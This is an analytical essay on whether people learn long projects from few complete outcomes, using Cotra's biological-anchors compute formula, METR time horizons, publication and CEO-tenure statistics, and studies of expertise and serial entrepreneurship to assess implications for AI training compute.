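# How people become competent at long projects after few complete outcomes, and what this implies for AI training compute

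## The counting argument and the forecast it is meant to correct

A researcher who spends a year on each project and works for forty years finishes about forty projects. Each project gives the researcher one complete outcome, the final result of the whole project. Forty outcomes are very little to learn from, and the researcher does not have them all until retirement. Yet many people believe that experienced researchers are good at research, and that some executives are good at running companies, even though each has had only about that many outcomes to learn from in their own work. Some infer that skill at long projects must come mainly from learning on short tasks such as experiments, drafts, calculations and meetings. This inference is the counting argument.

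The question of how people learn long projects from few outcomes matters to people who forecast the computation needed to train an AI system for long-horizon tasks, meaning tasks whose success becomes clear only months or years after the first decisions. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in response to feedback on what it did. If the only feedback on a year-long project is its result, developers must run the model through a year's worth of work for each piece of feedback, and they need an enormous number of pieces. If the model could learn the same skill from the same number of one-minute tasks, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about half a million.

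### The compute formula

The estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI, Cotra quantified this effect as the economy doubling every two and a half years, instead of about every twenty-five as it does now.

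Her question was how much computation it would have taken, with the methods of 2020, to train a single model with that effect. She counts computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. For the hypotheses to which she gives most weight, she multiplies three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount a person would experience or think in one second, so a fast machine might do several subjective years of work in a few hours. H is the effective horizon length, in subjective seconds. The term in brackets is the number of effective horizons that training requires. It grows with P, the number of parameters, and Cotra estimated the constants K and α from how data requirements had grown with size in earlier models.

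Cotra uses biology to set F. She starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and sets her median for a transformative model at ten times that, reasoning that human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones. She then derives a median of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks.

One of her examples applies the formula to a smaller problem, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a model larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. She sets H at one subjective hour, K at 1,700 and α at 0.8. Training then requires about 65 billion effective horizons, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. (Her printed working has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but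 only 3 × 10⁹ gives her answer.) The cost is proportional to H, so training the same model with feedback every minute would cost a sixtieth as much.

### What effective horizon length measures

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience needed, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model helps or hurts. Cotra's report measures this experience in subjective time. On AXRP she described it as the time a learner spends taking actions in sequence before it finds out whether it succeeded. That stretch counts as one data point.

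In her examples, the wait for feedback ranges from almost nothing to years. A language model predicts the next word and is scored at once. A program playing the strategy game StarCraft gets a win or a loss after ten minutes. A student works on a hard maths problem for an hour and then checks the answer in the back of the book. An animal lives for some years and either reproduces or does not. The definition uses an average because most jobs mix skills. A StarCraft player needs reflexes at every moment and a plan for the whole match, and only the plan has to be judged by the final result.

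H is different from the calendar length of a task. A project that runs from January to December contains about 2,000 hours of work at forty hours a week, or 7.2 million subjective seconds, while the calendar year has about 32 million seconds. H can be much shorter than either if the researcher finds out by March that a choice made in February was a bad one. Intermediate feedback is any such signal about the quality of the work that arrives before the complete outcome. Cotra makes a similar point about customer-service calls. A call lasts a few minutes, but much of what a model has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and the horizon for learning that is close to a single word. She also cites the program that OpenAI trained to play Dota, a team combat game. A typical game takes about twenty minutes by her account, and the program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes.

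On AXRP, Cotra also distinguished noise in the training signal from the length of the horizon. Suppose a program is learning to label photographs in ImageNet, a standard exercise, and a coin flip decides whether it receives feedback on each label. It needs more photographs to learn the same amount, but it can process them all at the same time because no label depends on the one before. A learner making coffee has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait for it to boil and pour before it receives any feedback. That feedback is perfectly clear, but the horizon is longer. More examples in parallel will deal with the noise, whereas the long horizon requires someone to supply new feedback along the way, such as a reward for each step in the right direction. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would be similar,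 because horizons had been growing. Programs that played Atari games in 2015 took account of only about the next seven seconds.

Readers today are most likely to confuse effective horizon length with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the time horizon as the length of tasks, measured by how long human professionals need for them, that a model can complete with 50% reliability. As David Rein explained in AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR assembles tasks that take people from a few seconds to eight or ten hours, times people on some of them and estimates the rest, and then finds the task length at which a model's success rate drops to the chosen level. The time horizon therefore describes what a finished model can do, while effective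 horizon length describes the problem it was trained on, and you can't infer one from the other. Developers might reach a time horizon of ten hours by giving feedback after every ten hours of work or after every word, and people who accept the counting argument expect something like the second method to achieve a lot.

### Three ranges and their cost

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered any value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She divided these values "somewhat arbitrarily" into three ranges, each spanning a factor of a thousand. Within each range, she gave equal probability to each factor of ten.

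| Range | Effective horizon length, in subjective seconds | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 10³ (about 17 minutes) | about 32 seconds | about 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 10³ to 10⁶ (about 12 days) | about 8.8 hours | about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 10⁶ to 10⁹ (about 32 years) | about 1 year | about 10³⁸ FLOP |

The report's text gives the lower end of the long range as 8.8 hours, apparently a slip for 10⁶ seconds. Cotra states that the three ranges are equally wide and that the long one has a median of about a year. If the long range started at 8.8 hours, neither statement would be true, and its median would be about 65 days.

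The long median is ten million times the short one. H alone accounts for a factor of one million. The medians are rounded and summarise wide probability distributions, which may be why they do not scale exactly with H.

To illustrate the long range, Cotra imagines a model that spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person gives feedback on the result. Dividing her long-range median by F and by a horizon of one year gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ effective horizons, or 300 trillion year-long attempts, compared with the researcher's forty. This gap makes the counting argument attractive, but it has two possible explanations. People may not learn long projects from complete outcomes, or they may do so but learn vastly more from each outcome than a machine would.

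### The argument in five premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A career contains few complete outcomes of long projects.
2. People become competent at long projects anyway.
3. So few complete outcomes cannot carry the learning that this competence requires.
4. What carries it is learning on short tasks.
5. Machines can learn long-horizon work in the same way.

Conclusion: the effective horizon length for transformative AI is short.

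Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims about working lives, and the argument needs both to hold for the same people in the same kind of work. A trade supports the argument only if people in it see few results, rather than hundreds, and still get better.

Premise 3, the inference that gives the argument its name, rests on more than the small number of outcomes. When a project fails, the researcher has to work out which of several hundred earlier decisions caused the failure. This problem is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the time between decision and result grows. A contributor to *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, an online discussion, gives a simple mathematical version. Theorists have proved upper bounds on how much reward a basic learner, one that keeps a separate estimate for every situation, forgoes while it is learning. Those bounds often contain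 the square of the task's length, and one that the contributor cites contains the length to the power of 3/2. Under that formula, a task a hundred times as long has a bound a thousand times as high. But these are upper limits, and the learner they describe, unlike people, carries nothing over from one situation to another. The mathematics therefore makes it plausible that a result alone teaches little, but it does not settle how much a person can learn from one.

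The obvious reply to premise 3 is that people have high sample efficiency, meaning they need few examples to learn almost anything. Someone who runs long projects well has usually run several of about that length before, and several may be enough. If so, they learned a good part of the skill from those projects, and they needed only a few because people need few examples in general. The implication for AI training would then be close to the opposite of the intended one, since a model with lower sample efficiency would need many more long projects than a person does.

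Premise 4 depends on transfer, which is improvement on one task caused by learning on another. It also relies on ruling out alternatives, so it is weaker if the list of alternatives is incomplete. Besides complete outcomes and short tasks, a researcher can learn from reading about other people's finished projects and from feedback partway through her own. She may also have something like a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from the current situation, which lets her judge a half-finished project much as a chess player judges a position without finishing the game.

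These alternatives affect the conclusion differently. If people learn mainly from intermediate feedback inside long projects, premise 4 is false as stated, because only long projects provide that feedback. The effective horizon length could still be short, though, because the feedback comes quickly. A value function, which estimates where a project is heading, helps only if the learner can acquire an accurate one. If that takes many finished projects, the learner still needs complete outcomes, but at an earlier stage.

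Premise 5 applies the argument about people to machines, but the two cases don't match exactly. H belongs to the training that produces a capable learner, whereas a career shows what a capable learner does afterwards. A new graduate already learns efficiently, but developers may have to create that ability through meta-learning, which is training that improves a system's ability to learn rather than its skill at one task. Cotra suspects that meta-learning could need horizons of months or years, because natural selection worked on animals over lifetimes of about that length. On her account, H could be long even if every working scientist learned the trade from short tasks.

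Even if all five premises hold, they don't establish how short H is. If the learning happens through feedback that arrives about once per working day, H is around 29,000 seconds, which is near the middle of Cotra's medium range. H would fall in her short range only if most of the learning came from feedback that arrives within seventeen minutes.

### Who argues for it and who doubts it

Parts of the argument appear more often than the whole, and some are in Cotra's own report. She describes a view in which short-horizon training accounts for most of the compute, because a model that learns to predict what comes next gets feedback at every step, builds up useful concepts, and then needs very little further training to apply them to other work. This applies premises 4 and 5 to machines without appealing to human careers. She also makes a remark similar in structure to the counting argument,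 that people can act to bring about results well beyond one generation. She takes this as a reason to expect some behaviour learned over short horizons to extend to longer ones. Her reasoning seems to be that selection works one generation at a time, so it cannot have trained that ability directly.

Cotra contrasts this with the view that if even one or ten per cent of the training data has to exercise long-horizon behaviour, that part will account for most of the training compute, however much the model learns from the rest. She began her investigation closer to this second view and ended it very uncertain between the two. She reports that differing intuitions on this point seemed to be an important source of disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive.

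Carl Shulman, who advised Open Philanthropy, comes close to premise 5 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether an AI system could get rapid feedback on something like research, where testing one idea might mean a training run costing ten million dollars. Shulman agreed that such experiments would be expensive and said developers would see whether they could build up the ability "by generalization" from small maths problems, programming problems and work with small networks. He offers this as something to try and does not support it by counting the projects a human researcher completes.

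A contributor to *the scale problem in ai*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that over longer periods, success depends more and more on plans that can survive large surprises of a kind nobody foresaw. A three-year project may well fail because the funder withdraws or a rival publishes first, but an afternoon's experiment is unlikely to. Agents that practise only on short problems would therefore see few such failures, and might need extremely hard training before the skill carried over to long projects. The contributor offers this as a possibility and reports no experiment. The researcher has the same difficulty, because if planning for such surprises is a large part of what she is good at, she can have had only a few dozen chances to learn it from her own projects.

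## How many complete outcomes a career provides

The researcher in the opening example had forty projects. Real careers include anywhere from one to several hundred, depending mostly on what counts as a project. A scientist might count a paper, a grant or a fifteen-year research programme. An executive might count a product, an acquisition or a whole term in charge.

### Papers

Papers are the easiest unit to count, and most people who publish have very few. *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) covers about 15 million authors in Scopus, a database of scientific publications, from 1996 to 2011. Fewer than 1% of them published something every year. Among the others, the median author had one publication and the mean was 4.9. These figures are somewhat too low for whole careers, because many authors started before 1996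 or continued after 2011, and because the database sometimes splits one person into two. *The skewness of scientific productivity* (Ruiz-Castillo and Costas, 2014) covers 17.2 million authors from 2003 to 2011, and its totals work out at a similarly low average of 2.8 articles each.

The numbers are this low mainly because people leave research. In *How Many Is Too Many?*, Larivière and Costas (2016) studied 28 million researchers, most of whom had very short careers. They think many of these people probably took a master's degree or a doctorate and then left research. In *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, Huang, Gates and colleagues (2019) reconstructed 1.5 million careers that had already ended, leaving out anyone with a single paper. Men had published an average of 13.2 papers over 11.0 years, and women 9.6 papers over 9.3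 years. Both published about 1.3 papers a year, close to the rate in the opening example, but their careers were only about a quarter as long as the one in that example.

Few of these people are the ones we mean when we say experienced researchers are good at research. People with long research records have far more papers. Researchers who published every year from 1996 to 2011 had a median of 94 publications in those sixteen years, and Ioannidis and colleagues found that at least one such researcher was an author on 87% of the papers with more than a thousand citations. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had won a competitive national fellowship and who averaged about 91 articles each. *The Natural History of a Musculoskeletal Clinical Researcher*, a study of 33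 hospital consultants who also do research, gives a median of 98.

Counting every paper gives an established scientist two or three times as many outcomes as the argument supposes, but most of those papers are largely other people's projects. *Authorship and citation patterns of highly cited biomedical researchers* covers 18,231 people in health-related fields, who averaged 188 articles: 9 written alone, 30 as first author, 55 as last author and 94 as a middle author. In these fields, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually heads the group. Counting only the papers they wrote alone or as first author leaves 39, almost exactly the forty in the example.

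### Programmes, terms and companies

A single paper is often one step in a longer effort, and a career contains far fewer of these efforts than papers. Horlings and Gurney (2012), in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle*, used a clustering program to group the publications of 43 physicists by shared title words and references, and treated each cluster as one problem area. The physicists averaged 424 publications but only 11 problem areas (range 4 to 32), and they stayed in an area for 13 years on average. By the time of the study, the average physicist had finished with six to seven areas and was still working in about four. Most of the sample had long and distinguished careers, so an ordinary physicist has probably finished with fewer.

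Grants fall in between. A researcher who held consecutive four-year grants for forty years would finish ten, whereas hardly anyone completes more than one doctorate.

Chief executives usually get one complete outcome, a single term in the job. *H2 2025 Equilar CEO Tracker* (Chen, 2026) covers the 64 who left companies in the Equilar 500, a list of large American firms, during 2025. They had served a median of 6.2 years and a mean of 7.7. Such averages vary a good deal from year to year. The *Global CEO Turnover Index* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) gives a worldwide mean for departing chief executives of 10.0 years in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6.6 in the same quarter of 2025. Few get a second term elsewhere. According to *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (Spencer Stuart, 2026), 84% of the chief executives appointed in 2025 by companies in that American share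 index were new to the role, and Fortune (2026) describes repeat chief executives as rare. A term does contain smaller projects, such as acquisitions. Someone who bought one company a year for 6.2 years would have six to learn from, though the later ones would hardly have had time to succeed or fail.

Most founders also get one attempt. Lafontaine and Shaw's *Serial Entrepreneurship* (2016) examined every shop and service business that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011, and found that people who had opened more than one ran 25.6% of them. Stanford Graduate School of Business puts the share at about 20% for Danish firms between 2001 and 2013. Both figures are shares of businesses, and the share of founders who try again must be lower because each repeat founder accounts for several businesses. In a Centre for Entrepreneurs (2016) survey of 135 British founders, those with more than one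 business had started between two and fifteen.

| Unit | People counted | Number per person |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Authors who did not publish every year, 1996–2011 (Ioannidis and colleagues) | median 1 |
| Paper | Scientists with at least two papers whose careers had ended (Huang and colleagues) | mean 13.2 (men), 9.6 (women) |
| Paper | Brazilian research fellows (Frota and colleagues) | mean about 91 |
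| Paper, as sole or first author | Highly cited health researchers (*Authorship and citation patterns*) | mean 39 |
| Four-year grant | Hypothetical researcher holding one at a time for forty years | 10 |
| Problem area | Physicists, mostly distinguished (Horlings and Gurney) | mean 11, of which 6 to 7 finished |
| Term as chief executive | Heads of large companies (Spencer Stuart; Fortune) | usually 1 |
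| Company founded | Owners of shops and service businesses in Texas (Lafontaine and Shaw) | usually 1 |
| Company founded | British founders of more than one business (Centre for Entrepreneurs) | 2 to 15 |

### Parallel projects and unclear results

People can get more complete outcomes by running several projects at once. The physicists worked in about four problem areas at a time once they were professors. A researcher who always had four year-long projects under way would finish 160 in forty years, although she could give each only a quarter of her time. She may also learn less from each extra result. If all four projects rely on the same faulty method, they will fail together, and she will learn roughly as much as she would from one failure.

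A group leader also sees how her students' and colleagues' projects turn out. As professors, the physicists were last author on about half of their papers and first or sole author on only a fifth. But a group leader makes fewer of the decisions on a student's project, so she learns less about her own judgement from its result, and the experience is closer to reading about a stranger's project.

Delay reduces the number of outcomes a person sees during a career. A scientist learns at publication that reviewers accepted the paper, but its importance may take years to emerge. Huang and colleagues measured a paper's impact by its citations over the ten years after publication. By that measure, a scientist with an eleven-year career will know the outcomes of only the one or two papers from the first year by the time the last one appears. The researcher with a forty-year career will retire without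 knowing how her last ten projects turned out. Chief executives also leave before they see the results of any decision that takes longer than their term to play out, and Spencer Stuart reports that nearly 40% of those who left American companies in 2025 had served less than five years.

Some results never become clear. A company may prosper after an acquisition, but nobody can run the same years again without the acquisition to see whether it helped.

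Premise 1 therefore holds easily when a project is a research programme, a company or a term in office. It holds for papers only if the count includes just those the scientist led. Forty is a reasonable estimate of the number of papers a scientist leads, but it is high for the other kinds of project.

### What forty results can teach

Suppose that each of the researcher's forty projects either succeeds or fails, and that she learns nothing else about any of them. A bit is the information you gain from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Forty results therefore contain at most 40 bits, about as much as five letters of ordinary computer text. If one outcome is more likely than the other, each result contains less than a bit on average. For someone who succeeds 80% of the time, most results are what she expected, and forty of them contain about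 29 bits.

Even with this limit, forty bits could be plenty for a researcher who only needs to choose among a few ways of working. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one object from a million if each halves the remaining possibilities, and forty are enough to pick out one from a trillion. A graded result, such as a profit figure, also provides more information than a yes or no. The bigger problem is that project results are unreliable, because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed.

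The standard error measures how far luck is likely to move an observed success rate from the true one. For a true rate p and n independent projects, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p at 50% and n at 40, that is about 8 percentage points. If many researchers all have exactly this ability and each complete forty projects, nearly three-quarters of them will have between 17 and 23 successes, and about 96% will have between 14 and 26, or 35% to 65%. Someone with 26 successes will look much more skilled than someone with 14, but the two may be equally good.

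To improve, the researcher needs to know which of her habits help, not just how often she succeeds. Say she is choosing between running a small pilot study before each project and going straight to the main experiment. One policy leads to success 60% of the time and the other 50%, but she doesn't know which is which. A ten-point advantage would be well worth having, but how many projects would she need to detect it?

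By the usual research standard, she should have at most a 5% chance of concluding that the policies differ if they are equal, and at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true gap is ten points. To meet the first condition, she can report a difference only if the gap she observes is at least 1.96 standard errors. To meet the second, the true gap must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, so that the observed gap falls below the threshold only one time in five. The true gap of ten points must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors, which makes one standard error about 3.6 points.

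With n projects under each policy, the standard error of the difference between the two observed rates is √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/n), or √(0.49/n). Setting this equal to 3.6 points gives an n of about 385, and a slightly more exact formula gives 388. She therefore needs roughly 390 projects under each policy, or 780 altogether. At one project a year, answering this one question about pilot studies would take nearly twenty careers.

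A working researcher could reasonably choose between two policies on weaker evidence than a journal requires. If she tried each policy on twenty projects and then adopted whichever had done better, she would choose correctly about 74% of the time, but the test would take her whole career and leave no projects on which to use the answer. She could test other habits on the same forty projects by varying each one independently. Each comparison would be as uncertain as the first, though, and if she tested twenty useless habits by the 5% standard, she should expect about one of them to pass by luck.

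Large differences are easier to find. Telling a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time takes about 23 projects under each, or 46 in total, slightly more than a career of forty projects allows. People can therefore learn from results alone that a habit is disastrous, but those who already avoid disasters can't refine their judgement much this way.

High sample efficiency would not remove this limit, because the uncertainty is in the results and any learner would face it. A better learner could start with more knowledge or notice more during each project, but that extra information would not come from the list of successes and failures. Even if we credit the physicists with every paper that carries their names, they averaged 424 results each, little more than half of what that single comparison requires. On any of these counts, comparing the results of whole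 projects cannot be the main way a person learns to run them.

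## Whether experience makes people better at slow-feedback work

If the results of whole projects teach so little, experienced people may be no better at long projects than they were at the start. Premise 2 of the counting argument, that they become competent anyway, needs checking, because a veteran may owe her good record to something other than experience. She may have been just as good on her first project, or she may be one of the few who stayed after less able or less lucky colleagues left. Her reputation may also be better than her results justify.

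### How selection imitates learning

Suppose 1,000 people start research careers. Half of them succeed in 80% of their projects, the other half succeed in 20%, and nobody improves. On average, 50% of first projects succeed. If everyone whose first project fails then leaves, 400 of the abler people and 100 of the others remain, and 68% of their second projects will succeed. Anyone who compares the two rates will conclude that experience helps.

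Following the same 500 people over time leads to the opposite mistake. All of them succeeded on their first project and only 68% on their second, so they seem to have got worse. Even if experience had raised the second figure to 80%, their results would still seem to decline. The early results of people who stay in a field include the luck that kept them there, which can hide what they learned.

Relying on reputation is another problem, because in many jobs nobody measures performance. Some researchers identify experts by their credentials or by asking colleagues, then study how those people reason. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler consider this approach risky. Their definition of expertise includes performing reproducibly better than other people.

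### When experience does produce skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The work must be regular enough that some cues reliably indicate what will happen next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues, which takes long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman and Klein mostly agreed about expertise, though they had expected not to, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuition was often right.

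Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Researchers found some who could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs the medical literature had not yet described. A nurse sees many infants and soon finds out which were ill. With enough repetitions, people can learn this way even when luck affects the results, as poker players do even though a good bet often loses.

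*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a blog post about education, describes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, and "wicked" ones, where it is absent or biased. Hogarth's example of someone working in a kind environment is a meteorologist. Kahneman and Klein retell one of his examples of a wicked environment, in which an early twentieth-century physician had frequent hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands, so he gave patients the disease and every result seemed to confirm his intuition.

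Long projects do badly on the second condition. Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts who get ample feedback on their short-term work, but whose feedback on long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman believes this makes people overconfident, because they succeed at the short-term tasks and so trust themselves on the long-term ones. This is a problem for the counting argument, because someone who is good at the short tasks within a project and confident about the whole will look competent at long projects whether or not she is.

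In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) asked why some professions develop skill and others don't. According to Kahneman and Klein, he found skill in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. Experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. The better group was distinguished by predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback, and material that stays the same while the expert studies it.

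Shanteau put physicists and mathematicians in the better group, but this may not support premise 2, because people can be skilled at some of their profession's tasks and not at others. He listed nurses, physicians and auditors in both groups for this reason. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud. Similarly, a physicist may be expert at solving a problem in an afternoon but not at choosing one to spend five years on.

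Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared the judgement of professionals, mostly in psychology and medicine, with a formula or other mechanical rule. The rule did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. These results don't show whether the professionals learned from experience, because those who lose to a formula may still be better than beginners. Testing that requires comparing them with people who lack the experience.

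Philip Tetlock collected long-term forecasts of political and economic events from highly educated, experienced experts and compared their accuracy with that of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein report that, after fifteen years of work, he found the experts had no advantage in forecasting political events. They conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history depends on too many small accidents. A person running a project may be able to learn more from experience than a forecaster can, because she can change course when something unexpected happens.

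### Scientists' careers

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, analysed the careers of 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least twenty years, with at least ten papers in total and at least one every five years. The team counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. By this count, a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. The same held in six other disciplines, including biology and economics, and for papers with a single author.

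In the careers Sinatra and colleagues studied, a physicist's most-cited paper was as likely to fall in the first half of their papers as in the second. Steady improvement would have clearly shifted it toward the second half. If physicists each wrote fifty papers and their typical citation count doubled gradually from the first to the last, the most-cited paper would fall in the second half about 70% of the time, even with as much luck as the study measured.

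Physicists do differ from one another, though. If everyone drew their citations from the same lottery, those with the most papers would have the biggest hits and nothing else would matter, and this does not match the records. Sinatra and colleagues therefore proposed a model in which the citations of a paper are the product of two numbers:

citations = Q × p

Q is specific to the scientist and stays constant throughout a career. The other number, p, is the potential of the project and is drawn at random from the same distribution for every scientist. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of Q is 0.21 and that of p is 0.93, so Q accounts for about 18% of the variation between papers. A scientist whose Q is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many citations as an average scientist would from the same project, while a project whose potential is one standard deviation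 above average gets about 2.6 times as many as an average project by the same scientist.

To test whether Q is constant, Sinatra and colleagues took 823 physicists with at least fifty papers each and estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of their work. For 95.1% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. This is a weak test for any one person. With 25 papers in each half, luck alone could easily make one estimate 1.7 times the other, so a physicist could improve quite a lot without the test detecting it. A general improvement would be much easier to detect, because luck averages out over hundreds of people. They found no systematic change in Q as careers went on.

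They acknowledge that their physicists had all survived twenty years of selection. They also found that scientists whose first ten papers were cited more were slightly more likely to stay in academia. This selection would make the survivors' early work look too good and could hide some learning, as with the 500 who passed their first project. It probably does not hide much, because best papers were still scattered at random when the team included everyone, however short their careers.

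Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of a project, but they say it might also reflect education, institution or the size of the field. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) shows that their findings could also be explained by an upgraded model in which scientists randomly copy citations from other papers. Earlier studies had tracked misprints from one reference list to the next and concluded that about 80% of citations are copied this way. If Simkin is right, the lasting differences between scientists may partly reflect how often people copy citations to their work.

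A scientist's performance varies slightly more than the model implies. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined the careers of 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists. The best work again fell at a random point in the sequence, but the second-best was often close to it. A scientist's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to be consecutive as expected by chance. Liu and colleagues explain this with hot streaks, periods when someone's work is well above their usual standard. About 90% of the scientists had at least one, typically lasting around 3.7 years, and most of those had only one.

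Accumulated experience is unlikely to explain hot streaks, because they were as likely to begin early in the sequence of papers as late. The quality of the work also fell back to roughly its former level when a streak ended, and a general skill at running projects should not vanish after four years. The pattern better fits one good idea that produces several papers and then runs out, and Liu and colleagues consider a version of that explanation.

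### Trying again after failure

Studies of successive papers mostly leave out failed projects. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined what people do after they fail. Its data included all 776,721 applications that 139,091 scientists made for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health from 1985 to 2015. It also covered 58,111 start-ups involving 253,579 people, and attacks by 3,178 terrorist organisations.

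Yin and colleagues compared people who eventually succeeded with those who failed and then made no further attempt for at least five years. The two groups had made about the same number of attempts, and their first attempts were equally good, as measured by reviewers' scores for grant applications and the money investors put in for start-ups. Those who would eventually succeed did better on their second attempt, while the others did not. The successful group also took less and less time between attempts. Given one grant applicant from each group, the researchers could pick the one who eventually got a grant nearly 70% of the time, using only the timing of the first three failures.

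This is the best evidence so far that some people learn from their own failures, though it has weaknesses. For grants, the successful group's improvement from first to second attempt had a p-value of 0.09, meaning chance would produce a gain at least that large about 9% of the time. The improvement from the first attempt to the last failure before success is much more convincing, with a p-value of about one in a hundred million, but with so many applications even a tiny gain would produce a p-value that low. For start-ups, quality was measured by what investors were willing to pay, which depends partly on reputation. The team also sorted people by outcome, so the results do not show that the average applicant improves.

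Yin and colleagues built a model of how such learning could work. An attempt has many components, such as the budget, preliminary data and data management plan in a grant application. For each component, the applicant finds the best version from her last k attempts, whose quality x* is between 0 and 1. She then writes a new version with probability (1 − x*)^α, and otherwise reuses the old one. A new version gets a random quality score. The lower α is, the more often she replaces work that was already good.

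An applicant who remembers none of her earlier attempts (k = 0) never improves. The benefit of remembering more appears suddenly once k passes 1/α, rather than growing smoothly. In a simulation with α at 0.6, applicants who remembered only their last attempt soon stopped improving, while those who remembered the last two kept improving. Applicants who remembered three would improve as fast as those who remembered every earlier attempt.

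Under this model, a person could learn to do a long project from very few earlier ones, which seems to contradict premise 3. But the model makes this learning easy by assuming that the applicant knows how good each component was. Someone who submits an application with thirty components gets thirty scores back, so she has no credit assignment problem to solve. If she learned only that the application had failed, she would not know which components to keep. Grant applications also get feedback fairly quickly. The reviewers' scores arrive before the research begins, so an applicant can become very good at winning grants without becoming any better at the projects they fund.

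### Founders and chief executives

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,753 founders who joined venture-capital-backed companies between 1986 and 2000. A company counted as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. After adjusting for other differences, first-time founders succeeded 21% of the time, founders who had failed before 22%, and founders who had succeeded before 30%.

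If experience were what mattered, founders should learn from a failed company too, but those who have failed seem to succeed only one percentage point more often than first-time founders. The sample contains 1,037 later ventures, and if roughly 63% of them followed a failure, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about four. Selection also makes the effect harder to interpret, because founders who have failed are probably less able than average. In the example of 1,000 researchers who never improve, those who failed their first project would succeed only 32% of the time on a second. So if founders who have failed do as well as first-time founders, experience may have made up for their lower ability.

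A rough calculation takes account of this. If all founders tried again and nothing about them had changed, those who had succeeded and those who had failed would together do as well as beginners. About 21% of beginners succeed, so the combined success rate of the two groups would be 0.21 × 30% + 0.79 × 22%, or nearly 24%. That is almost three points above the beginners' rate. The difference reflects everything that changes between a first and a second company, including what founders learn, how investors and customers treat them, and which of them manage to raise money again.

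Gompers and colleagues think that both skill and reputation contribute. They distinguish choosing when and where to start a company from running it. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had picked a good year and industry the first time were more likely to do so again, which is hard to explain by luck. Their later companies also outperformed others in the same industry and year, perhaps because good engineers and cautious customers prefer founders with a record of success. But these founders may already have had a talent for timing before they started their first company.

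The unadjusted figures show the same apparent decline as those for the 500 researchers. Founders who started more than one company succeeded with 36.7% of their first companies and 29.1% of their later ones. This is probably because those who do well the first time find it easier to start again, not because founding a company makes people worse at it. Pang and Levinson (2023), in the research poster *Returns of Firms Founded by Serial Entrepreneurs*, make the same point about investors' returns. They presume that very few people who fail start a second company, and they think this helps explain why repeat founders' average return is so high.

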